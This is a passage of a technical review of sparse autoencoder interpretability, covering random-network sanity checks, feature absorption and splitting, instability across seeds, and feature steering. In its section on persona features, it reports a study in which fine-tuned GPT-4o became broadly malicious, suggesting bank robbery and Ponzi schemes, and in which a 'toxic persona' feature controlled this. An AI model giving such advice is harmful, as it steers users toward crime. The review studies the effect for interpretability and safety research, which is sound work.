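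In the larger models, the labels predicted when features fire about as well for random networks as for trained ones. In a control where every occurrence of a word entered the trained model as fresh random noise, the labels did little better than chance. So the labelling method finds patterns even in a network that has learned nothing, as long as the same word always enters in the same form. In the smallest models, the labels did noticeably worse for random networks than for trained ones, which agrees with an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues in a one-layer model.

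### The text or the model?

These results support a general objection to reading a dictionary of features as a description of the model. An SAE is trained only on activations, and activations depend on the text as well as on the model. Text has a sparse structure of its own, because any given passage mentions only a few of the things that people write about. Heap and colleagues show with a little algebra how this structure can pass through a network that has learned nothing. Let $\mathbf{z}$ list the strengths of the properties present in the text, nearly all of them zero. Suppose the input to a layer is

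$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

where each column of $\mathbf{D}$ is the direction for one property and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is a little noise. If the layer multiplies this by a matrix of random weights $\mathbf{W}$, the result is

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The directions have changed, but $\mathbf{z}$ is the same sparse list. An SAE trained on the output could recover $\mathbf{z}$, and its features could get accurate labels, even though the layer only scrambled its input. Real layers also apply functions such as ReLU, but in small experiments the sparse structure survived these too, and random layers sometimes appeared to increase sparsity.

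An accurate label therefore doesn't show whether training gave the model a representation of the concept. Representing the structure of text helps a model predict it, so a feature can reflect both the text and something the model learned. Finding out whether it reflects something learned requires a test that would give a different result on a network that had learned nothing.

Méloux and colleagues propose applying the same method to the trained network and to copies with random weights, and counting a finding only if random networks rarely produce one as strong. With 19 random copies, a result that beats all of them would occur by chance one time in 20. The researcher should search every copy as thoroughly as the trained network. If the "coffee" feature is the best match among 30,000, it should be compared with the best match among 30,000 in each random copy. When Méloux and colleagues applied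 their test to classifiers like the one for film reviews, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker. They consider the test a very low bar, since passing it rules out only the possibility that the network has learned nothing relevant.

### Random dictionaries

Researchers can also randomize the SAE instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compares ordinary SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The table gives results for one type of SAE at the middle of the model, averaged over three training runs. The second column is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single most useful feature to detect a concept such as positive sentiment. Guessing would score 0.50. The third column measures whether editing features can change one fact about a city,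 such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

| | Variance explained | Classifying with one feature | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels predicted when features fire almost as well for an SAE with directions kept near random values as for a fully trained one. GPT-4o-mini labeled each feature from up to 15 of its top-activating passages, then used the label to predict whether the feature would fire on 50 passages that activated it and 50 random ones that did not. Its average accuracy was 0.88 for the near-random SAE and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

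The near-random SAE is less random than it sounds, however. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Suppose a feature starts in a random direction $\mathbf{r}$, and the model uses a direction $\mathbf{d}$ at right angles to it. Training can move the feature to

$$\mathbf{v} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{d}$$

which satisfies the rule and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $\mathbf{d}$. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The feature could therefore learn a good deal about $\mathbf{d}$, and its encoder was free to learn as well. When the encoder weights really were random, only about 30% of features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7.

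The fully trained SAEs also outperformed the random versions more often than the headline comparison suggests. In 30 comparisons across two models and several layers and types of SAE, they explained significantly more variance every time, and were significantly better at classification in 21 and at editing in 20. Still, the random versions came close enough to show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence of a good dictionary. As with the salmon, the problem is chance matches: among 73,728 features, one will probably match a concept such as positive sentiment by luck.

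In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on artificial activations, so they knew which directions the SAEs should find. They built the activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions much more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. If real models are similar, SAEs are most likely to miss rare concepts. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

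### Features that hold up

Defenders of SAEs can accept these results. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reported that several interpretability researchers considered the random-network finding valid but thought the labelling procedure partly explained it. A test that passes almost any feature tied to a recurring word will give two dictionaries similar average scores, even if one also contains features that are much more abstract.

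Heap and colleagues found evidence of such a difference. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, so the features became less tied to particular words. In random networks it stayed low. High entropy alone doesn't make a feature abstract, because the control with random noise had high entropy too. But the trained models combined it with accurate labels, and neither the random networks nor the control did.

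Some individual features are also hard to explain as structure that passed through from the text. The "coffee" feature that Ronge and colleagues studied in layer 18 fires on the English, German and Japanese words for coffee. Nothing would make a network with random weights represent "coffee" and its Japanese equivalent in the same direction, so the match is good evidence that Llama learned it. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature passed a similar check in more languages. Another of Ronge and colleagues' examples, labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness", fired on words from "grief" to "aching". When the researchers turned it up, Llama continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a sad story.

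Paulo and colleagues found that their labels were much more accurate for SAE features than for neurons, even when they made the comparison fairer by keeping only the most active neurons on each token. But a label that accurately describes when a feature fires can still overstate how much of the concept the feature covers. The coffee feature in layer 18 did not fire on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema" in a passage about a café. Gaps like these can arise when a narrower feature fires in place of a general one.

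## Does each concept have one feature?

If a dictionary divides a concept such as coffee among several features, finding one of them does not locate the concept. The division depends on how many features the dictionary has, how strongly training discourages them from firing together and, to a surprising degree, the random numbers that training starts from.

### One family at three sizes

Feature splitting is easiest to follow in a single family of features. Bricken and colleagues described a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that split into three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) tracks, across nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 features, a family that fires on inputs beginning with the letter "a". The family comes from embedding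 models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a computer can search or compare texts. The table shows how often the family's broadest feature fired on inputs with four different beginnings, at three of the nine sizes.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

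In the smallest dictionary, one feature covers all four beginnings, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, "ab", "ap" and "as" each have their own feature, which activates on 78% to 89% of inputs with that beginning and almost none of the others, and the broad feature misses most inputs that don't begin with "ah". In the largest dictionary, the broad feature is back, alongside narrow features for all four beginnings. All three dictionaries describe the same model, but someone who had only the middle one might conclude that the model has no general representation of an initial "a", while someone with either of the others would conclude that it does.

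The general direction was still present in the middle dictionary. Peng and colleagues rewrote the middle dictionary's directions as combinations of the directions in the largest dictionary. The "ab" feature was roughly 0.85 times the direction for "ab" plus 0.36 times the direction for "a", and the "ap" and "as" features were similar mixtures. Since each narrow feature carried some of the general direction, no single feature had to fire for the whole family.

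The number of active features mattered as well as size. These SAEs keep a fixed number of features active on each text, 32 in the smaller ones and 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs to 128, the broad feature no longer faded at the middle sizes. Whether "a" has its own feature therefore depended on a setting the researchers chose.

### Why a general feature goes silent

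A limit on active features has this effect because it favors dictionaries that use one feature where two would be more natural. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, worked out the consequences for a general concept, "starts with S", and a specific one, the word "short".

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction $\mathbf{g}$ and "short" by a direction $\mathbf{s}$. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. Since "short" starts with S, the activation on that token contains both at strength 1:

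$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$$

We would like a dictionary with one feature for each direction. On "short", both features fire at strength 1, together rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ exactly, and incur a sparsity penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$.

Now let the "short" feature point in the combined direction $\mathbf{v} = (\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1. This feature can rebuild the activation alone, because

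$$\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$$

and the penalty is only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the cheaper arrangement, in which the general feature is silent on "short".

The general feature still has to fire on other words, such as "snake", where the activation contains $\mathbf{g}$ but not $\mathbf{s}$. An encoder with direction $\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}$ fires on these words and stays inactive on "short". Its output is $(\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}) \cdot \mathbf{g} = 1$ on "snake" and $(\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}) \cdot (\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}) = 1 - 1 = 0$ on "short". The feature now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'". The penalty on other S words is unchanged, so if a fraction $q$ of all tokens are "short", the average penalty falls by about $0.59q$, which is above zero however rare the word is.

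Training can also reach this arrangement gradually. If the "short" feature has taken over a share $\delta$ of the general direction, it points along $\mathbf{s} + \delta\mathbf{g}$, the general feature fires at $1 - \delta$, and the penalty on "short" is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Every small step towards silence reduces the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove the same thing for a penalty that ignores the length of the directions, under which the merged feature costs only 1. They call the effect feature absorption.

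The argument depends on "short" never occurring without an initial S. In a simulation with four independent properties, an SAE recovered all four. When one property could occur only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general property into the specific one's feature. When the specific property occurred without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1. SAEs that limit the number of active features instead of penalizing them behave similarly, because merging two features allows a third to be active.

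Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B by prompting it for the first letters of words. One SAE in layer 3 had a feature, number 6510, that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. It fired on most S words but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word such as "SHORT", fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

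Ablating feature 1085 on "short" reduced Gemma's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect almost disappeared. So the feature for the word "short" also carried information about the word's first letter. A label such as "the word 'short'" would accurately describe when this feature fires, but it would not show that Gemma relies on the feature for spelling.

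They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection for Gemma 2, and others they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Absorption was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active features. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place. Spelling is unusually clear-cut, since every word has one first letter, so the rates may not carry over to a concept like deception.

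Training SAEs on more data does not seem to reduce absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens and found no systematic fall in absorption. The SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption. This makes sense if the penalty causes absorption, because more data lets training follow the penalty more closely.

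Absorption also makes weak firings harder to interpret. In one simulation, Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general property. Its feature fired at 0.22 when both properties were fully present, and not at all when the general property fell to 0.75. A weak firing can therefore accompany a concept that is strongly present. It can also reflect a different concept, as when the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other bridges. Some features remain polysemantic. Peng and colleagues describe one, from a dictionary of 4,096 features, that fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film characters. The largest dictionary mostly separated these concepts.

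### Features made of other features

Perhaps there is a correct dictionary size, and these problems come from using a different one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They define a canonical set of features as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into simpler ones).

A procedure called stitching tests whether a small SAE is complete by adding features to it from a larger one. If an added feature carries new information, the smaller SAE reconstructs the model's activations better. If the feature duplicates what is already there, reconstruction gets worse because the SAE counts the same information twice. In a comparison of SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2 small, the 657 features that had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with everything in the smaller SAE tended to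 improve its reconstruction, so small SAEs leave out information that larger ones capture. One of these features fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest feature in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3.

Absorption is also a reason not to default to the largest dictionary available. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time and a sparsity penalty of 2. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", which reduces the penalty to 1.41. This larger dictionary is sparser, but it no longer has a single feature for blue.

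Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. The first SAE, trained on GPT-2 small, had 49,152 features, and the meta-SAE approximated each one's direction using about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German things, electricity, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system had parts for mobile phones, operating systems and, oddly, Californian cities, among others. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size to the meta-SAE, which suggests that many features in large dictionaries are combinations of features in small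 ones.

This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is not a unit for the model. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Two directions can also overlap because their concepts are related, even if neither is built from the other. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits their task and are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied two small models and did not test dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

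### The same data, a different seed

One way to test uniqueness is to train dictionaries of the same size with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting weights. If a dictionary lists the model's real features, a new seed should change little except their order.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) pairs each feature in one SAE with one feature in another so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It counts a pair as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both produce that pair, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 45° between the two directions, which is still far closer than chance. Two SAEs with 32,768 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared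 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Features that recur across seeds tend to have better labels, but many unmatched features have good labels too. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on the detection test. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had almost nothing in common with it. Researchers using only the second seed would have had no reason to think the model had such a feature.

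The overlap varies widely. Using a similar measure, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *FaithfulSAE* that 54% of features recurred across two seeds in GPT-2 small, 22% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 11% in an 8-billion-parameter one. Those SAEs were trained on only 100 to 150 million tokens, which probably lowered the figures. Ghosh and colleagues used the same kind of matching to compare SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. The quality of the SAEs' reconstructions of Gemma's activations changed far less, so it is little help in judging whether individual features would recur.

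The design of the SAE also matters. In the main experiment of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and counted how many of the other SAEs contained a match for each feature. The table compares four designs with about 60 active features per token. The first uses the usual sparsity penalty. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, TopK keeps only the 64 strongest features on each token, and HierarchicalTopK is also trained to reconstruct the model's activations well from fewer features.

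| Design | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 0.88 | 72% | 3% |
| TopK | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

The older penalty gives the most repeatable features but the worst reconstruction. Longer training helped TopK, but even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features almost never reappeared.

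These unstable features contribute less to the model's predictions. Because they fire less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features, but removing them still damaged GPT-2's predictions less than removing the stable ones. The unstable features' labels were also more superficial. About 39% mentioned fragments of words, compared with 11% for stable features.

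Recurrence also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which label scores did not do in Heap and colleagues' larger models. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many labels still scored well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. A recurring feature is therefore more likely to reflect something the model learned, although recurrence alone does not show that the model uses it.

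### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some features that don't reappear when an SAE is retrained may still reflect real structure in the model's activations. Gerasimov and colleagues took the directions of all the unstable features in one SAE and found the lower-dimensional subspace of the activation space that best contained them. The same subspace fitted the unstable features of other SAEs nearly as well, so these features occupied much the same region in each run even though their individual directions changed.

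Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to show how features can be unstable across seeds. They built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 directions almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

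The days of the week, which Engels and colleagues found arranged in a circle, are a natural example of a concept that needs a plane. Suppose the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has four features for them, pointing right, up, left and down. (Activations can't be negative, so opposite directions need separate features.) A day at angle $\theta$ activates at most two of them, with strengths $|\cos\theta|$ and $|\sin\theta|$, and together these rebuild it exactly. Averaged over the week, the penalty is about

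$$\frac{4}{\pi} \approx 1.27$$

Rotating all four features by 30° changes the average penalty by less than 1%, and the features still rebuild each day's data exactly. Because the two sets score almost equally well, the random seed determines which one training finds.

The labels change with the rotation. If Monday is at 0°, the first feature fires at 1 on Monday and at 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday before the rotation, and an explainer model might well label it "Monday". After a rotation towards Tuesday, it fires at 0.93 on Tuesday and 0.87 on Monday, so the label might become "Tuesday". Both labels roughly fit the text, but the model requires neither feature as a unit.

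A larger dictionary could give each day its own feature and reduce the penalty to 1. "Monday" would then be an accurate label, but only the arrangement of the seven directions would show that Monday falls between Sunday and Tuesday. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) mentions days and months as cases in which the overlap between directions may reflect a real relationship. Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 in this example, and neighbouring months on a similar circle would have 0.87. A method that tried to remove all such overlap would destroy the information about the order of days and months.

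### Attempts at repair

The best-known fix for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next, and each must reconstruct the activations using only its own features. Ghosh and colleagues trained a version with 16,384 features, and its settings imply that the first 512 features must do this alone, as must the first 1,536, and so on up to the full set.

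Nesting changes the calculation for "short". A common concept such as "starts with S" is likely to be in the innermost dictionary, while "short" is likely to be further out. The innermost dictionary then can't represent $\mathbf{s}$, so its squared error in reconstructing $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$ is 1 if the general feature fires and 2 if it doesn't. Training therefore now penalizes the general feature for not firing on "short". Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption with nesting, but slightly worse reconstruction.

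Nesting can fix absorption only when the general concept and the specific one are at different levels of the nest. Two features at the same level can still absorb each other. The designer also chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries, so the resulting hierarchy is partly a product of that choice. Nesting doesn't help with a concept represented as a circle, because a circle has no general and specific members to separate.

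Other researchers have tried to make features more consistent across seeds. Cho and colleagues suspected that SAEs become unstable when they train on text unfamiliar to the model, so they trained SAEs on text that each model had generated itself. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features then recurred, compared with 13% to 22% for three collections of instructions and answers. But ordinary web text did as well or better in all five models where they tried it. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. Its features were much more stable than those of an ordinary SAE, and it reconstructed activations nearly as well.

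Agreement between runs is useful, but it can't correct an error that every run makes. Whatever the seed, the sparsity penalty favors a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short". A feature could therefore reappear in all 96 runs and miss similar words in each.

### Is splitting temporary?

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about splitting, which they see as a stage that dictionaries pass through on the way to a real hierarchy. They assume that a model's vectors are sums of a few directions from a fixed list, and call these directions atoms. They prove that, with the right number of active features, larger dictionaries recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common. A small dictionary may have to merge atoms that often occur together, as with "a" and "ab", but a large enough one should recover both the general atom and the specific ones.

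Their experiments fit this account. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't look for sparse descriptions. The largest dictionary also contained sensible hierarchies, such as from food to potatoes to hash browns. Peng and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had too strong a penalty. In those SAEs, features for places near the Golden Gate Bridge, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, had similar directions, which could mean that each had absorbed some of a general San Francisco direction.

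This result is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that two seeds agree less as dictionaries grow. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, which is 2% of the largest dictionary. A dictionary can keep a core of common features as it grows, while most of the features it adds are rare and depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose found that rarely firing features were generally the least likely to recur across seeds. This is unfortunate for safety research, because the concepts of most interest, such as a plan to deceive the user, are presumably rare.

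The results from embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, may not carry over to language models that write text. Nobody has yet shown that the lost general features return in the residual stream of such a model. Researchers also don't know the right number of active features in advance. If the optimistic view is correct, one dictionary could in principle be privileged, but there is no established way to tell when we have found it.

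### Locating a direction, a family or a plane

Splitting and absorption happen in the dictionary, and the model's own representation may be simpler. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Gemma's activations, and it identified the first letter of a word more accurately than any SAE's features did. The "short" feature affected Gemma's spelling through its component along the classifier's direction. This is evidence that Gemma represents "starts with S" along one direction in that layer, even though no feature corresponds to it exactly. But training a classifier requires someone to think of the concept first and collect labelled examples, whereas dictionaries were attractive because they might reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for.

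A localization claim can also be about a family of features, such as feature 6510 together with all the features that absorb "starts with S" on particular words. Some members are easy to find. In one Gemma dictionary, "starts with L" had split into one feature for capital L and one for lower-case l, and a classifier that used both was clearly better than one that used either alone. Absorbing features are much harder to find, because each may cover only a single word. If researchers missed them and ablated only feature 6510, Gemma would still be able to identify the first letter of "short", and the researchers might wrongly conclude that it stores first letters somewhere else entirely.

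A family of features can pass the test more easily than a single feature, but it can also pass just by being large, since removing the whole dictionary destroys the ability. The claim that a family localizes a concept is therefore informative only if the family is small, its members are fixed before the test, and removing equally large sets of other features does much less damage.

The days of the week are best localized to a plane. SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different features that still lie in the same plane. Engels and colleagues also provided causal evidence for this by moving a model's state around the circle in that plane.

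If a concept is divided among several features, an argument can't rely on any one of them being complete. When the "deception" feature doesn't activate while a model helps to write a phishing email, a narrower feature for phishing may have activated instead. The model may also represent deception even if the dictionary has no feature for it, just as the embedding model still represented an initial "a" when the dictionary of 2,048 features barely captured it.

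## Does changing a feature change what its label names?

Even an accurate label describes only where a feature fires. To learn what the feature does, researchers have to change it and see how the output changes. They can run the same prompt twice with only that feature different and attribute any systematic difference in the output to the change, which they can't do from correlations alone.

### A feature for a toxic persona

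Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report a striking positive result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) on incorrect advice about car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

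Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o and looked for features whose average activation rose after fine-tuning. They took 1,000 features with large increases, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Adding the direction of the strongest, feature 10, made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less malicious.

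The researchers then labelled each of the ten features based on the texts on which it fired most strongly. Feature 10 fired on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so they called it "toxic persona". Six of the others had labels related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. This is good evidence for the labels, because the researchers had picked the features for their effects, not for these texts. But two of the ten had labels for miscellaneous fiction and first-person narrative, and nobody would have predicted from those labels that the features could make GPT-4o malicious.

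Fine-tuning also raises the toxic persona feature's activation without any steering. The size of the rise separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the activation rose with 5% bad examples, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. The score did not rise until bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In Wang and Veitch's experiment on truthfulness, by contrast, a trained edit could work at a place in the model that normally carried no signal about truthfulness.

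However, misalignment is not localized to feature 10. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with the feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew which behaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

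*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found the same two-way control in four open models. It traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. The models became misaligned when fine-tuned on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material, but not when fine-tuned on the documents themselves.

### Side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an earlier study of Claude 3 Sonnet, found more mixed results. It tested 29 features related to social bias and politics, and some had the effects their labels suggested. Turning up a feature for multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and turning up one for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%.

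Other effects were harder to predict. When the strength of a feature that fires on discussions of gender bias went from −5 to 5, the gender bias score rose by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, though it did not appear to fire on text about immigration. A feature labelled for immigration changed those answers by only about 4%. Anti-abortion and anti-immigration opinions may go together in Claude's training data. If so, the anti-abortion label is accurate and the side effect reflects an association in the model.

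The effects also depended on steering strength, as they did in Ronge and colleagues' tests. At strengths below −5 or above 5, general knowledge scores fell sharply for all 29 features. Anthropic also found in preliminary tests that changing the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering, so such side effects may not be specific to features.

### Reading and writing

There is a simple reason why a feature's effect can differ from what makes it fire. A feature has one set of weights that reads the activations and another that writes to them. We can compare each with the model's vocabulary:

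$$\mathbf{s}^{\text{in}}_i = \mathbf{W}_E\,\mathbf{e}_i \qquad\qquad \mathbf{s}^{\text{out}}_i = \mathbf{W}_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{v}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the feature's encoder and decoder weights. The matrix $\mathbf{W}_E$ turns each input token into a vector, and $\mathbf{W}_U$ turns the model's final vector into a score for each possible next token. The first list ranks the tokens most likely to make the feature fire, and the second ranks the tokens the feature most directly promotes.

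Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated both lists for features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and checked whether the top tokens formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". In Llama, the input lists were coherent mainly in the early layers and the output lists mainly in the late ones. In Gemma, about a quarter of features had a coherent output list. That fraction depends on thresholds the researchers set partly by eye, and a feature without a coherent list may do something that has no associated words, such as directing the model's attention. Removing a feature with a coherent output list changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature without one, in 88–100% of pairs at each layer tested.

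Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes. The output score measures how much steering with the feature raises those 20 tokens in the model's predictions. In random samples of features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, few scored high on both.

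One early feature fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering hard with it made Gemma repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A later feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. This feature can be related to hair despite its input score of 0, because a feature that helps to predict the word "hair" is most useful just before the word appears. It might fire on "she brushed her", and a label based on those words would leave out its role in predicting "hair".

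Arad and colleagues report that choosing features by output score improves steering two- to threefold over the published figures for AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. In their own runs, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another, and the higher averages exclude features that failed the filter. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. Still, the output score predicted which features would steer well, while the inputs that activated them did not.

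Researchers can also base labels on a feature's effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires on sentences about business competition and promotes the idea of war. Together, these suggest more specific phrases, such as "trade war" and "bidding war". To test a label, they gave a judge model three sets of steered text and asked which one the label fitted, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge was right 49% of the time with labels based on activating text and 57% with labels based on promoted tokens. Ordinary labels, which are based on activating text, therefore carry some information about effects.

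Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output label was either more general or described a different aspect of the same feature. Agreement is probably lower among labels in general, because the comparison used only labels that had passed tests of both firing and effect.

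The same feature may have different effects on different prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B on many prompts and measured how the score of every possible next token changed. If a feature always had the same effect, these changes would all point in the same direction. Only 25 of 10,632 features associated with recalling which country a city is in met their criteria for a single consistent direction, as did only three of 239 pairings of a feature with a task such as copying or rule-following.

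A label can be accurate even when its feature promotes different words in different prompts. A feature that helps a model copy an earlier word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The label "copies an earlier word" could then be accurate, although no fixed list of words would describe the feature's effect.

### Why observation cannot settle the effect of an intervention

Researchers often steer the features whose activations most closely track a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that these are not reliably the most effective features to steer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that in general no amount of such activation evidence can determine what an intervention will do.

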